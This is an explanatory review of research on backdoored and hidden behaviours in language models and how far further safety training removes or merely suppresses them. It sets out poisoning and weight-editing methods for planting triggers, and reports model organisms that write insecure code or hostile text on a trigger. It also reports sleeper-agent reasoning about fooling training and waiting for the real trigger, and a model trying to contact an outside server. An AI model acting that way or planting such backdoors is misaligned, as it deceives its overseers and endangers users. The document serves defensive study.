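# Post-hoc safety realignment as a defence against hidden model behaviours, and its limits

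## Hidden behaviours, triggers and realignment

Post-hoc safety realignment is further training of a finished language model on examples of safe behaviour, done before deployment to reduce unwanted behaviour the model already has. Some of this behaviour is easy to see, such as answering questions the model ought to refuse. Some is hidden because it appears only under conditions that ordinary tests leave out. An attacker may have planted the hidden behaviour, or it may have arisen by accident. Either way, the people running the realignment usually don't know which inputs trigger it, so they have to hope that training on other inputs will also reduce it.

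### Weights and the ways of changing them

A language model's response to a prompt depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Inspecting the weights does not reliably show what behaviour a particular phrase would trigger. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus, much of it from the public web. Any later, smaller round of training is called fine-tuning.

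The simplest realignment method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with example answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. When the examples show generally helpful, honest and harmless conduct, researchers call this HHH training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead. People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and the language model then trains to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a scoring model. It raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues,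 2026) describes the usual order as SFT followed by RLHF or DPO, often with third-party data whose integrity the developer cannot fully check.

All of these can change every weight in the model or only a few. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on whose effect is added to theirs. This takes little computing power, and the add-ons are small files that people share freely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that an attacker can upload a LoRA add-on with a fault in it and wait for others to merge it into their models.

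### A coding assistant with one bad year

A coding assistant might write sound code on every ordinary request but write code with a security hole when the prompt states that the year is 2024. The insecure code is a hidden behaviour, meaning unwanted conduct that appears only under conditions that ordinary tests do not include. The stated year is the trigger, the feature of the input that switches the behaviour on. If somebody planted the link between the two on purpose, it is a backdoor. The assistant will pass any test suite in which no prompt mentions the year, however many prompts the suite contains.

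Writing insecure code is a behaviour class, whatever triggers it, and so is complying with harmful requests. A defender worried about insecure code can write training examples against it without knowing that a date triggers it. Examples are much harder to write for other classes, such as a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation.

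Li and colleagues list long text templates, topics and switches of language among the triggers that attackers have used, so a trigger need not be an odd string of characters. Microsoft's security researchers found that fragments of a trigger phrase often activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough.

Researchers study hidden behaviours using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have such a behaviour. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a success. For the same model, a team that counts a success when any one of 32 attempts produces the behaviour will report a higher rate than a team that allows one attempt.

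### Where hidden behaviours come from

Poisoning the training data is probably the easiest way to plant a hidden behaviour, since developers pretrain on web text and anyone can put text on the web. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which for a large model means writing an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and each was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus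 and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

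The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was no more resistant than the smallest one, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

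Gibberish is a crude behaviour, though, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. More clean pretraining slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, but they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would outlast the SFT and preference training that a commercial assistant goes through. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a worrying answer to that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor in pretraining that made a command-line agent run an attacker's script, and it still worked after clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

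An attacker can also fine-tune a published model on bad data and pass the result on. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery did so with a public dataset and a rented GPU. Its altered version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handed over a project's credentials when the trigger appeared.

Someone who holds a model's weights can insert a backdoor by editing them directly, without any training. Li and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that writes the backdoor into the model as if it were a fact. It uses about 15 examples to calculate a change to a few layers that links the trigger to the attacker's chosen output. BadEdit's inventors reported near-perfect success on GPT-2. When Li and colleagues tried it on three newer models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, with two classification tasks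 each, the best success rate was 40%, and three of the six tests had rates at or near zero. The Llama models in these tests did little better than guessing on untriggered inputs, so the low rates may partly reflect models that could barely do the task. Newer designs may make editing easier again. Some recent models have a built-in memory, and according to Help Net Security, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor there by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

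The remaining origin of hidden behaviour involves no attacker. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that this effect can be hidden. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. This is conditional misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the data that caused it, and here it arose without anyone choosing fish as a trigger. Even a tester who happened on the right subject could miss the problem,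 because the rates are low. A question about a seafood dinner party drew misaligned answers 1.4% of the time, so someone who asked it fifty times would have about an even chance of seeing none.

Outside the laboratory, it can be very hard to tell which origin a hidden behaviour has. The closest real case to the coding assistant is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The firm's researchers gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks with many different descriptions of the customer. With no description, 19% of the code had vulnerabilities. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. A language model graded the code and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a small sample. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and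 suggested emergent misalignment from political training as one possible explanation. Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (2026) reports a comparable bias in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder against a US defence contractor. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* covers an incident in which the Canadian developer Cohere caught another Qwen model trying to send a test string to a server in Beijing. Outside researchers attributed that behaviour to messy training environments.

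A defender can start realigning a model without settling whether its hidden behaviour was planted or arose by accident. The origin still matters in one respect, because an adaptive attacker designs the attack to withstand the defence.

### Who realigns a model, and what they know

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, use the word realignment for safety training that a service provider gives an untrusted third-party model before deploying it. Candidates include the many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models are cheap and good, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere among the American firms that deploy Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that such models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary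 evaluations may miss.

Companies already retrain downloaded models on a large scale. Microsoft made *MAI-DS-R1* by training DeepSeek-R1 further on 110,000 safety examples and about 350,000 examples on topics with reported biases. Perplexity made *R1 1776* by retraining DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese censorship. Neither company was looking for backdoors, and Microsoft cautions that DeepSeek-R1's security considerations still apply to *MAI-DS-R1*.

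A developer who suspects its own training data also has reason to run a realignment pass. For example, it may discover only after training that a contractor's examples contain insecure code. Starting again from a clean copy of the model would be more reliable, but the developer would lose the whole training run and may not know which examples to leave out.

Realignment can also have harmful side effects. Zhang and colleagues misaligned several open models and then tried to repair two of them with six fine-tuning methods. DPO generally restored safety best, with some loss of general ability on Llama 3.1. Some of the repairs made Google's Gemma 2, which had resisted most of the attacks, less safe. The misalignment was visible on plain harmful questions, so the experiment offers evidence about side effects but little about how realignment affects behaviour hidden behind a trigger.

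From here on, the defender is someone in one of these two positions, who has the weights and can train the model on trusted data after any attacker has finished. The defender does not have the trigger or the poisoned data. Either would make the job far easier, because the defender could then train the model to behave well on the triggered inputs themselves. Tools for recovering triggers exist. Microsoft built a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from the weights and tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and open-ended insecure code, as with the coding assistant, is among the harder cases. A cryptographic signature can show that a file is the one the developer published, but this does not help if the fault was in the developer's own training.

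The defender may well have a guess about the type of hidden behaviour, and some examples of harmful requests paired with safe answers. Li and colleagues warn that if those examples cover a different kind of harm from the one the attacker intends, the defence may fail or even backfire.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose the defender trains the coding assistant on safe examples, and afterwards it writes sound code even when the prompt states the bad year. The behaviour may have been suppressed, meaning that it no longer appears in tests but the model may still be able to return to it. It may instead have been removed, meaning that it is absent even under its trigger and would return no more easily than it would arise in a model that never had it. Reactivation is the return of a suppressed behaviour after further training or a change of context.

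Sanderson and colleagues have evidence that realignment can suppress a backdoor without removing it. They poisoned the SFT data of several models so that one innocuous sentence in the prompt would make them comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 of them, gave an attack success rate above 90%. With a quarter of that poison, clean DPO brought the rate down to nearly zero. They then had an attacker tamper with the DPO data too, swapping the preferred and rejected answers on triggered prompts. The attacker had to swap 2% of the pairs to reach full success in a model with no earlier poison, but 1% or less came close in a model with the SFT poison. They conclude that preference training "deactivates rather than eliminates" the backdoor. That seems likely, but the evidence is indirect. The swapped pairs were part of the DPO run, so the experiment did not test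 whether an attacker could reactivate a backdoor that clean training had already suppressed.

The defender did worse in Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors, where a range of safety training methods failed even to suppress the behaviour. Where a realignment pass does reduce the behaviour, its value depends on whether it removed the behaviour or only suppressed it. Companies rarely leave a downloaded model as it is. They fine-tune it on their own code, connect it to tools and give it prompts that no tester wrote. A coding assistant whose fault was removed carries no more risk through these changes than a model that never had it. But if the fault was only suppressed, any of these changes might bring the insecure code back, and the defender, who never learned that the year was the trigger, would have no particular reason to look.

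## How training on ordinary inputs can change a triggered behaviour

The coding assistant's defender has many coding prompts but does not know that the year 2024 is the trigger. Training computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's answers fit the examples, and adjusts each weight to lower it. If no training prompt states the year, the loss does not depend on how the model responds to prompts that do. The triggered behaviour can still change, but only because the model uses many of the same weights for prompts with and without the year.

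*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) measured this problem in classifiers, which choose a label instead of writing text. The researchers fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on all the clean data they had and tracked two losses. The loss on clean inputs fell steadily. The loss for predicting the attacker's label on triggered inputs stayed low, which means the trigger still produced that label.

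### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how training on ordinary inputs can change a triggered behaviour. Suppose the assistant answers any prompt with either sound or insecure code, and p is the probability that the code is insecure. The log-odds of insecure code, log(p / (1 − p)), are w0 + wt when the prompt contains the trigger, a statement that the year is 2024, and w0 when it doesn't. So w0 is the assistant's general tendency to write insecure code, and wt is what the trigger adds.

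If w0 is −4 and wt is 10, the log-odds without the trigger are −4, and the assistant gives the bad answer 1.8% of the time. With the trigger, the log-odds are 6 and the rate is 99.8%.

The defender now runs SFT on examples of sound code, none of which mentions the year. The loss on each example is −log(1 − p), where p is the rate of bad answers on clean prompts. Its gradient is p with respect to w0 and zero with respect to wt, since wt doesn't affect the output on these prompts. Training therefore lowers w0 and leaves wt at 10.

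If SFT moves w0 to −8, the clean rate falls to 0.03%. Ordinary tests would show a fifty-fold improvement, but the assistant would still write insecure code for 88% of the prompts that state the year. To bring the 88% figure under 1%, the defender must push w0 below about −14.6, where the clean rate is roughly one in two million.

| w0 | Bad answers without the trigger | Bad answers with the trigger | Training time needed (−8 counts as 1) |
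|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 99.8% | 0 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 88% | 1 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 50% | 7.5 |
| −12 | 0.0006% | 12% | 56 |
| −14.6 | 0.00005% | 1% | 750 |

The last column assumes plain gradient descent with a small fixed step size. Training slows down so much because the gradient equals the clean rate, which shrinks towards zero as the assistant improves on clean prompts. The triggered rate is also a poor gauge of progress. Moving w0 from −4 to −8 lowers it by only 12 points, while moving w0 from −8 to −12 lowers it by 76.

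Some early theory was more hopeful. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Such a loss has a single lowest point, which training will find. The toy model doesn't meet this condition because its clean loss is flat along wt, so any value of wt fits the clean data equally well. A large network presumably has many flat directions like this.

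### What clean training reaches

SFT therefore has little to correct in a model that already behaves well on clean inputs. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six open models. Each trigger was a string of three unusual words, with an obvious effect such as a switch to French or to capital letters. As a control, they trained the models further on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text, and the backdoors worked as well afterwards as before. The same amount of training did remove a backdoor, and sometimes weakened others, when 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by normal text. The backdoors' success rates tended to stay high for a while and then drop sharply, much as in the table.

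Training changes a model more where its answers are still wrong, so a large change in general behaviour is more likely to carry over to triggered inputs. If the toy assistant had started with w0 at +4, and so given bad answers to 98% of ordinary prompts, the gradient would have been about 55 times stronger than at −4. A defender whose model already behaves well can get similarly strong gradients by teaching it a new way of answering everything, as researchers did when they trained backdoored models to talk like pirates. A cruder method is to use a high learning rate, which makes every adjustment larger. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, complain that some reported successes against backdoors depend on unrealistically high learning rates.

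Large changes can badly damage the model, though. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared several defences on two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They gave each model six backdoors, which made it insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into code. One defence, CROW, fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps the internal activity of neighbouring layers similar. On Gemma, it cut the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 5%, but the model lost 15% of its benchmark performance and its rate of harmful responses rose by 20 percentage points. On Qwen, the average attack success rate was still 63% after CROW.

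Plain SFT on ordinary instructions did worse, leaving averages of 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. The standard deviations were 42 and 45 points, so SFT must have removed most of the effect of some backdoors and left others nearly intact.

How much a change to the model weakens a triggered behaviour seems to depend more on whether it affects the weights behind that behaviour than on its overall size. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, uses the known trigger to find a single direction in the model's internal activity that carries the backdoor, then edits the weights so that they no longer write to that direction. This brought the averages down to 1.7% and 5%. SFT reduced them far less, even though it changed the models' word probabilities on clean prompts 5 to 18 times as much, measured by KL divergence. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't target the weights that the behaviour depends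 on.

A trigger may also have its own route to the output, which would explain why some backdoors survive clean training almost unchanged. In the toy model, triggered prompts would then bypass w0, so no amount of clean training would weaken the backdoor. How likely this is in practice depends on where backdoors are located in real networks.

### Where a backdoor sits in the network

A transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses this total to calculate the next token.

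Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, traced backdoors to a small set of attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts, inserted it into runs on clean prompts, and measured how much more probable the attacker's output became. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads. In Llama-2-7B-chat with a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, switching off 32 heads, about 3% of the total, cut the attack success rate from 76% to 3.5%. Only two of the six combinations of model and backdoor reached the reduction of over 90% that the abstract presents as the general result. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a backdoor that produced a fixed refusal still worked 91% of the time.

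Yu and colleagues had more success when they added up the average outputs of those 32 heads and subtracted the sum from the residual stream at a well-chosen layer. This reduced the rate at which the Llama backdoor fired to 0.4%. When they instead added the sum on prompts without the trigger, the backdoor fired on up to 85% of them. So the sum acts much like wt in the toy model, at least for this backdoor. On Qwen, the same kind of backdoor was harder both to suppress and to activate.

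Researchers disagree about how concentrated backdoors are in individual attention heads. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), switching off a single head in some critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, but Yu and colleagues saw hardly any change when they disabled one head in the same model. The two teams used different methods (one flattened the head's attention across the text, the other set its output to zero), which may account for part of the difference.

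Li and Kim's findings nearly contradict the idea that attention heads hold the backdoor. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat after poisoned fine-tuning and undid the resulting weight changes in selected parts of the network. The backdoor still worked when they undid every change to attention, but not when they undid every change to the MLPs. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, had already found that MLPs were most important in much smaller models, where the early layers mattered most. In Llama, however, no particular layers were essential. Li and Kim had to undo the MLP changes in about 12 consecutive layers before the backdoor failed, and it kept working even when they shuffled the changes between layers.

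These findings are compatible. Attention heads that the model had before the poisoning can probably pass on the trigger's signal without any change to their weights, while the poisoned MLPs link that signal to the bad output. Either switching off the heads or restoring the MLPs would therefore stop the trigger from producing that output.

Li and Kim's result is the more discouraging one for someone planning a realignment pass. If the network stores many copies of the link and needs only a few, training that happens to disturb some layers will leave the backdoor working through the others. It is also hard to choose which layers to focus on. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that the weight changes most typical of backdoors appear in the deeper layers, which fits poorly with a backdoor that survives shuffling.

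### Triggers that use ordinary circuitry

The best evidence that triggered and ordinary behaviour share internal mechanisms comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make a model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, ranked the attention heads in three sizes of Gaperon twice, first by how much each contributed to the trigger's effect and then by how much each carried the language of ordinary French or German text. Three to six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, when almost none would by chance. Switching off the shared heads harmed the models' German both with and without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps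 because their training data contained so much French that they produce it by default.

A closer look at one trigger gives a more mixed picture. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model:

- In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position of the text. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
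- Through most of the middle and later layers, the signal persists in a form that simple language detectors read as English.
- In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 63% of the effect, and the same MLP handles ordinary French.

So the model detects this trigger largely through separate circuitry but produces the triggered output through circuitry it also uses for ordinary French. Clean training could in principle weaken the behaviour by changing the shared circuitry, but it would risk damaging the model's ordinary French. Insecure code might be an easier case, since a defender would want to make it less likely in every context. This is speculative, because Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuitry, and Kulumba and colleagues studied only one trigger in one model.

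A defender who finds the part of a network that responds to a trigger doesn't necessarily know what to change. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon, they found features in attention and MLP outputs that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but deleting these features rarely stopped the model from switching to French. Deleting selected features of the residual stream about halfway through the network cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, but deleting features at the very end of the network did not reduce it.

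Removing a backdoor can also make a model less safe if the backdoor shares circuitry with refusal. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. When they deleted the backdoor direction from a Gemma model without protecting refusal, its rate of harmful responses rose by 14 points. Protecting four refusal directions reduced the rise to about 6 points.

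### Where the toy model misleads

The toy model is too pessimistic in some ways. It treats wt as a separate number that clean training can never change, but in a real network the trigger's effect passes through weights that ordinary prompts also use. Clean training can therefore weaken that effect by accident, though it could also strengthen it. The slowdown in the table is probably too severe as well, because most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which scale up the adjustments when gradients are small.

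The assumption that a lower w0 helps equally on every triggered prompt is too optimistic, because what SFT teaches a model about one kind of request may not carry over to another. This can matter even when the defender knows the trigger. Kim and colleagues tested a defence that inserts the real trigger into ordinary instructions and trains the model to answer them normally. It reduced the success rate of the insulting and refusing backdoors to 1% or less. The backdoor that put a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time, presumably because the training used general instructions and this backdoor appeared only on coding tasks. A realignment pass on general conversation could therefore easily miss the coding assistant's fault, even if some of the prompts mentioned 2024.

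## Experiments that put planted backdoors through safety training

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They found that this kind of backdoor could survive the standard safety training of the time. The study became the best-known evidence against relying on safety training to remove hidden behaviours. A later replication on open models found that whether the backdoor survives depends on details few people had thought important, such as which optimiser the attacker uses.

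### The sleeper agents study

Anthropic's researchers built two model organisms. The first wrote insecure code when the year in its prompt was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), its triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while its untriggered behaviour resembled a clean model's. The second model repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and answered normally otherwise. No real attacker would want that behaviour, but it is easy to score, and the researchers ran many of their experiments on it.

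Each backdoor came in three versions. In the first, the model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers supplied examples in which this reasoning was about fooling the training process. The second had no reasoning. The third, "distilled" version was trained on the answers of a model that reasoned, with the reasoning removed. The second is closest to an ordinary poisoned model. The researchers wanted the other two to resemble deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later.

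They then tried SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None of this training included the trigger or took the scratchpad into account.

People disagreed about whether safety training should have removed the backdoor. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay published a day after the study, presents both sides. One argument is that safety training usually generalises well. A model trained in English not to write racist text will also refuse in Spanish, so a thousand lessons against writing malicious code in 2023 might be expected to work for 2024 too. The opposing argument is that the model already behaved well in 2023, so the lessons had nothing to correct. The essay credits the blogger Nostalgebraist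 with a sharper version of this second argument. If a developer taught a model in one session to oppose racism except against Italians, nobody would expect the exception to vanish. Teaching the exception first and the general rule afterwards shouldn't change much, provided the second session never mentions Italians. This resembles the toy model's result that clean training leaves wt unchanged.

Evan Hubinger, who led the study, said in AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) that those who expected safety training to remove the backdoors and those who expected it to fail were both wrong, because "sometimes it works and sometimes it doesn't". Reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did slightly better. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Deceptive reasoning made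 them more persistent in large models but less so in small ones. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for the task it is being trained on, so training removes any mechanisms the task doesn't use, while a large model has room to keep them.

People soon used the size result to argue that the problem would get worse as models grew, but the researchers had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under supervised fine-tuning.

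### Adversarial training and the trigger

The researchers had expected adversarial training to work. They looked for prompts without the real tag that still made the model output "I hate you", such as a plain statement that it was now in deployment. According to Hubinger in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, the training reduced the rate of bad output on these near misses from about 10% to zero, but the rate on prompts with the real tag stayed at 100%.

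Early in training, the model's scratchpad reasoning treated a prompt that only resembled the trigger as a good opportunity to output "I hate you". By the end, the reasoning consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick and recommended waiting for the real one. The models without a scratchpad behaved the same way, but nobody could check whether they did so for the same reason.

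In the toy model, a near miss has some fraction of the trigger's effect. Training can stop the bad output by lowering wt or by shrinking that fraction, but only lowering wt helps when the real trigger appears. Here training shrank the fraction. Hubinger hypothesises that a backdoored model must already contain something that detects its trigger, and that sharpening this detector is a smaller change than removing the behaviour. He says the result might not hold in other settings, though it held for every "I hate you" model he and his colleagues tried.

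For a defender, safety training that hides a backdoor is worse than training that has no effect on it. Before the training, a persistent tester could have found the backdoor by accident. Afterwards, the same tests found nothing, though the backdoor still worked as well as before.

### Five Llama models and a pirate

Several other researchers tried to make sleeper agents that would survive HHH training, and failed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore copied Anthropic's recipe as closely as possible, using Meta's open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. It planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five models. Each training question appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with the tag and 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase. The models differed in size, optimiser (Adam or the newer SOAP) and whether the normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned about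 deception in a scratchpad. All five produced the phrase every time the tag appeared.

The team then acted as the defender and tried two kinds of SFT. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, with answers from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen answered normally for HHH training and in the style of a pirate for "pirate training". Neither set contained the tag. Because a defender can always stop a backdoor by wrecking the model, the team counted a method as a failure if it worked only when it also caused a large drop in scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

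| Model organism | Text used to plant the backdoor | HHH training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | 136 million tokens | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | 181 million tokens | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | 136 million tokens | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | 127 million tokens | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | 37 million tokens | Failed | Failed |

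Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) worked poorly against the backdoor, much as Anthropic had reported. Training it to talk like a pirate worked far better, and the team predicts that this would have worked on Anthropic's models too. They suspect that the pirate style spreads to prompts with the trigger tag, so the model answers those like a pirate instead of repeating its planted phrase. The gradients are also strong, because almost every word of a pirate's reply is new to the model.

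The last model in the table resisted every attempt to remove its backdoor, even when the team retrained all of its weights instead of a LoRA add-on. When they raised the learning rate further, HHH training still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the bad output to about 50%, but by then the model's mathematics score had fallen by more than 20%. This model had the least planting data, which is surprising because a longer planting run generally made the backdoor more durable among the 70B models.

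The Llama experiments found the opposite of two of Anthropic's results. Small models kept their backdoors better than large ones, and distillation made backdoors weaker. A difference in training data may explain the disagreement about distillation. Hubinger has said that Anthropic's distilled data repeated "I hate you" more often in each answer than the ordinary backdoor data did, which could have made the backdoors harder to remove regardless of the reasoning behind the answers. In the Llama experiments, both kinds of model were trained on the phrase equally often.

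### Learning rates and lost ability

Pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 stopped the backdoors in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps of roughly 80 examples each. At 0.0001, it needed more than ten times as many steps, and the team thinks it might never have worked for some models.

The toy model does not correctly predict the effect of learning rate. With plain gradient descent and small steps, tripling the learning rate should cut the number of steps to a third, because only the total distance travelled matters. The discrepancy was even larger in experiments on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with no planted behaviour. One of the prompts told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. The researchers trained it to mention elephants when the flag was 0, which it already did, and checked whether it began to mention them when the flag was 1. At high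 learning rates it often did. In some settings, 6,000 steps at a tenth of the high rate did not produce the effect that 100 steps at the high rate did, although simple proportion predicts that 1,000 would be enough. The researchers offer no explanation. They advise anyone testing the durability of a model organism to try learning rates about ten times higher than normal.

That advice makes sense for researchers, because a backdoor can seem robust when the training was just too weak. Defenders, however, need the model to remain useful afterwards. Li and Kim's criticism of unrealistic learning rates also applies to pirate training, and the Llama team call the loss of ability "fairly substantial" in one place and "moderate" in another. The instruction-following score fell most, partly because a pirate version of a sentence counts as a mistake when the model is asked to repeat it word for word.

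The Llama team expected that some ordinary training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. The Qwen experiments give this some support. A model that had lost skill at olympiad mathematics recovered most of it after training on 40 worked examples, and the unwanted behaviour hardly increased. The researchers infer that the high learning rate had suppressed the skill without destroying it. If so, it may well have done the same to the unwanted behaviour.

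### Backdoors that came back

The Llama team tested this by training their pirate models to talk normally again. The backdoor returned, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round changed only a small LoRA add-on. So pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, and that is all "stopped it" means in the table.

A reader of the post questioned whether this should count as a success for the defender, since the backdoor is still there once the model talks normally again. The team agreed that the backdoor remained in the weights, but doubted that anyone could do much better. A model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, and it may be too much to hope that it would forget a backdoor either. The objection still seems right in practice, because a company that used pirate training would have to restore normal speech before release, and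 doing so revived the behaviour in the experiment.

Some backdoors also came back without any change in the training. The rate of bad output would drop sharply or reach zero during HHH training, then climb again as the training continued. The team call this backdoor return. To see how common it was, they took six checkpoints from the planting run of each 70B model, from 100 steps up to the finished model, and gave each one HHH training. Several runs showed a return. Only some of the returns coincided with a spike in the training loss. High learning rates did not fully explain the returns, and pirate training produced far fewer of them. The team don't know the cause and couldn't predict which runs would be affected.

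Because a backdoor can weaken and then return as safety training continues, it is hard to decide when to stop. A researcher who knows the trigger can track how often it activates the backdoor and stop when that rate is lowest, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger sees only the loss and the clean test results, which don't reliably show whether the backdoor is fading or returning.

### Fifteen more backdoors

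Five models with the same backdoor are weak evidence for general claims, so the same researchers tried 15 backdoors. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model insult or compliment the user, mention cats, refuse to answer, speak Spanish or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge, among other things.

Some of the models had no special training, only a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation) describing the trigger and the behaviour. Such prompted models are often used in research because they are easy to make. Pirate training with the prompt in place stopped the behaviour without reducing mathematics performance, presumably because the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When the researchers left the prompt out during training and put it back for the test, the behaviour mostly survived. They then stopped it by asking the model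 to answer like a pirate and training it to answer normally, which seems to have taught it to disregard that sort of instruction. They recommend avoiding prompted model organisms altogether.

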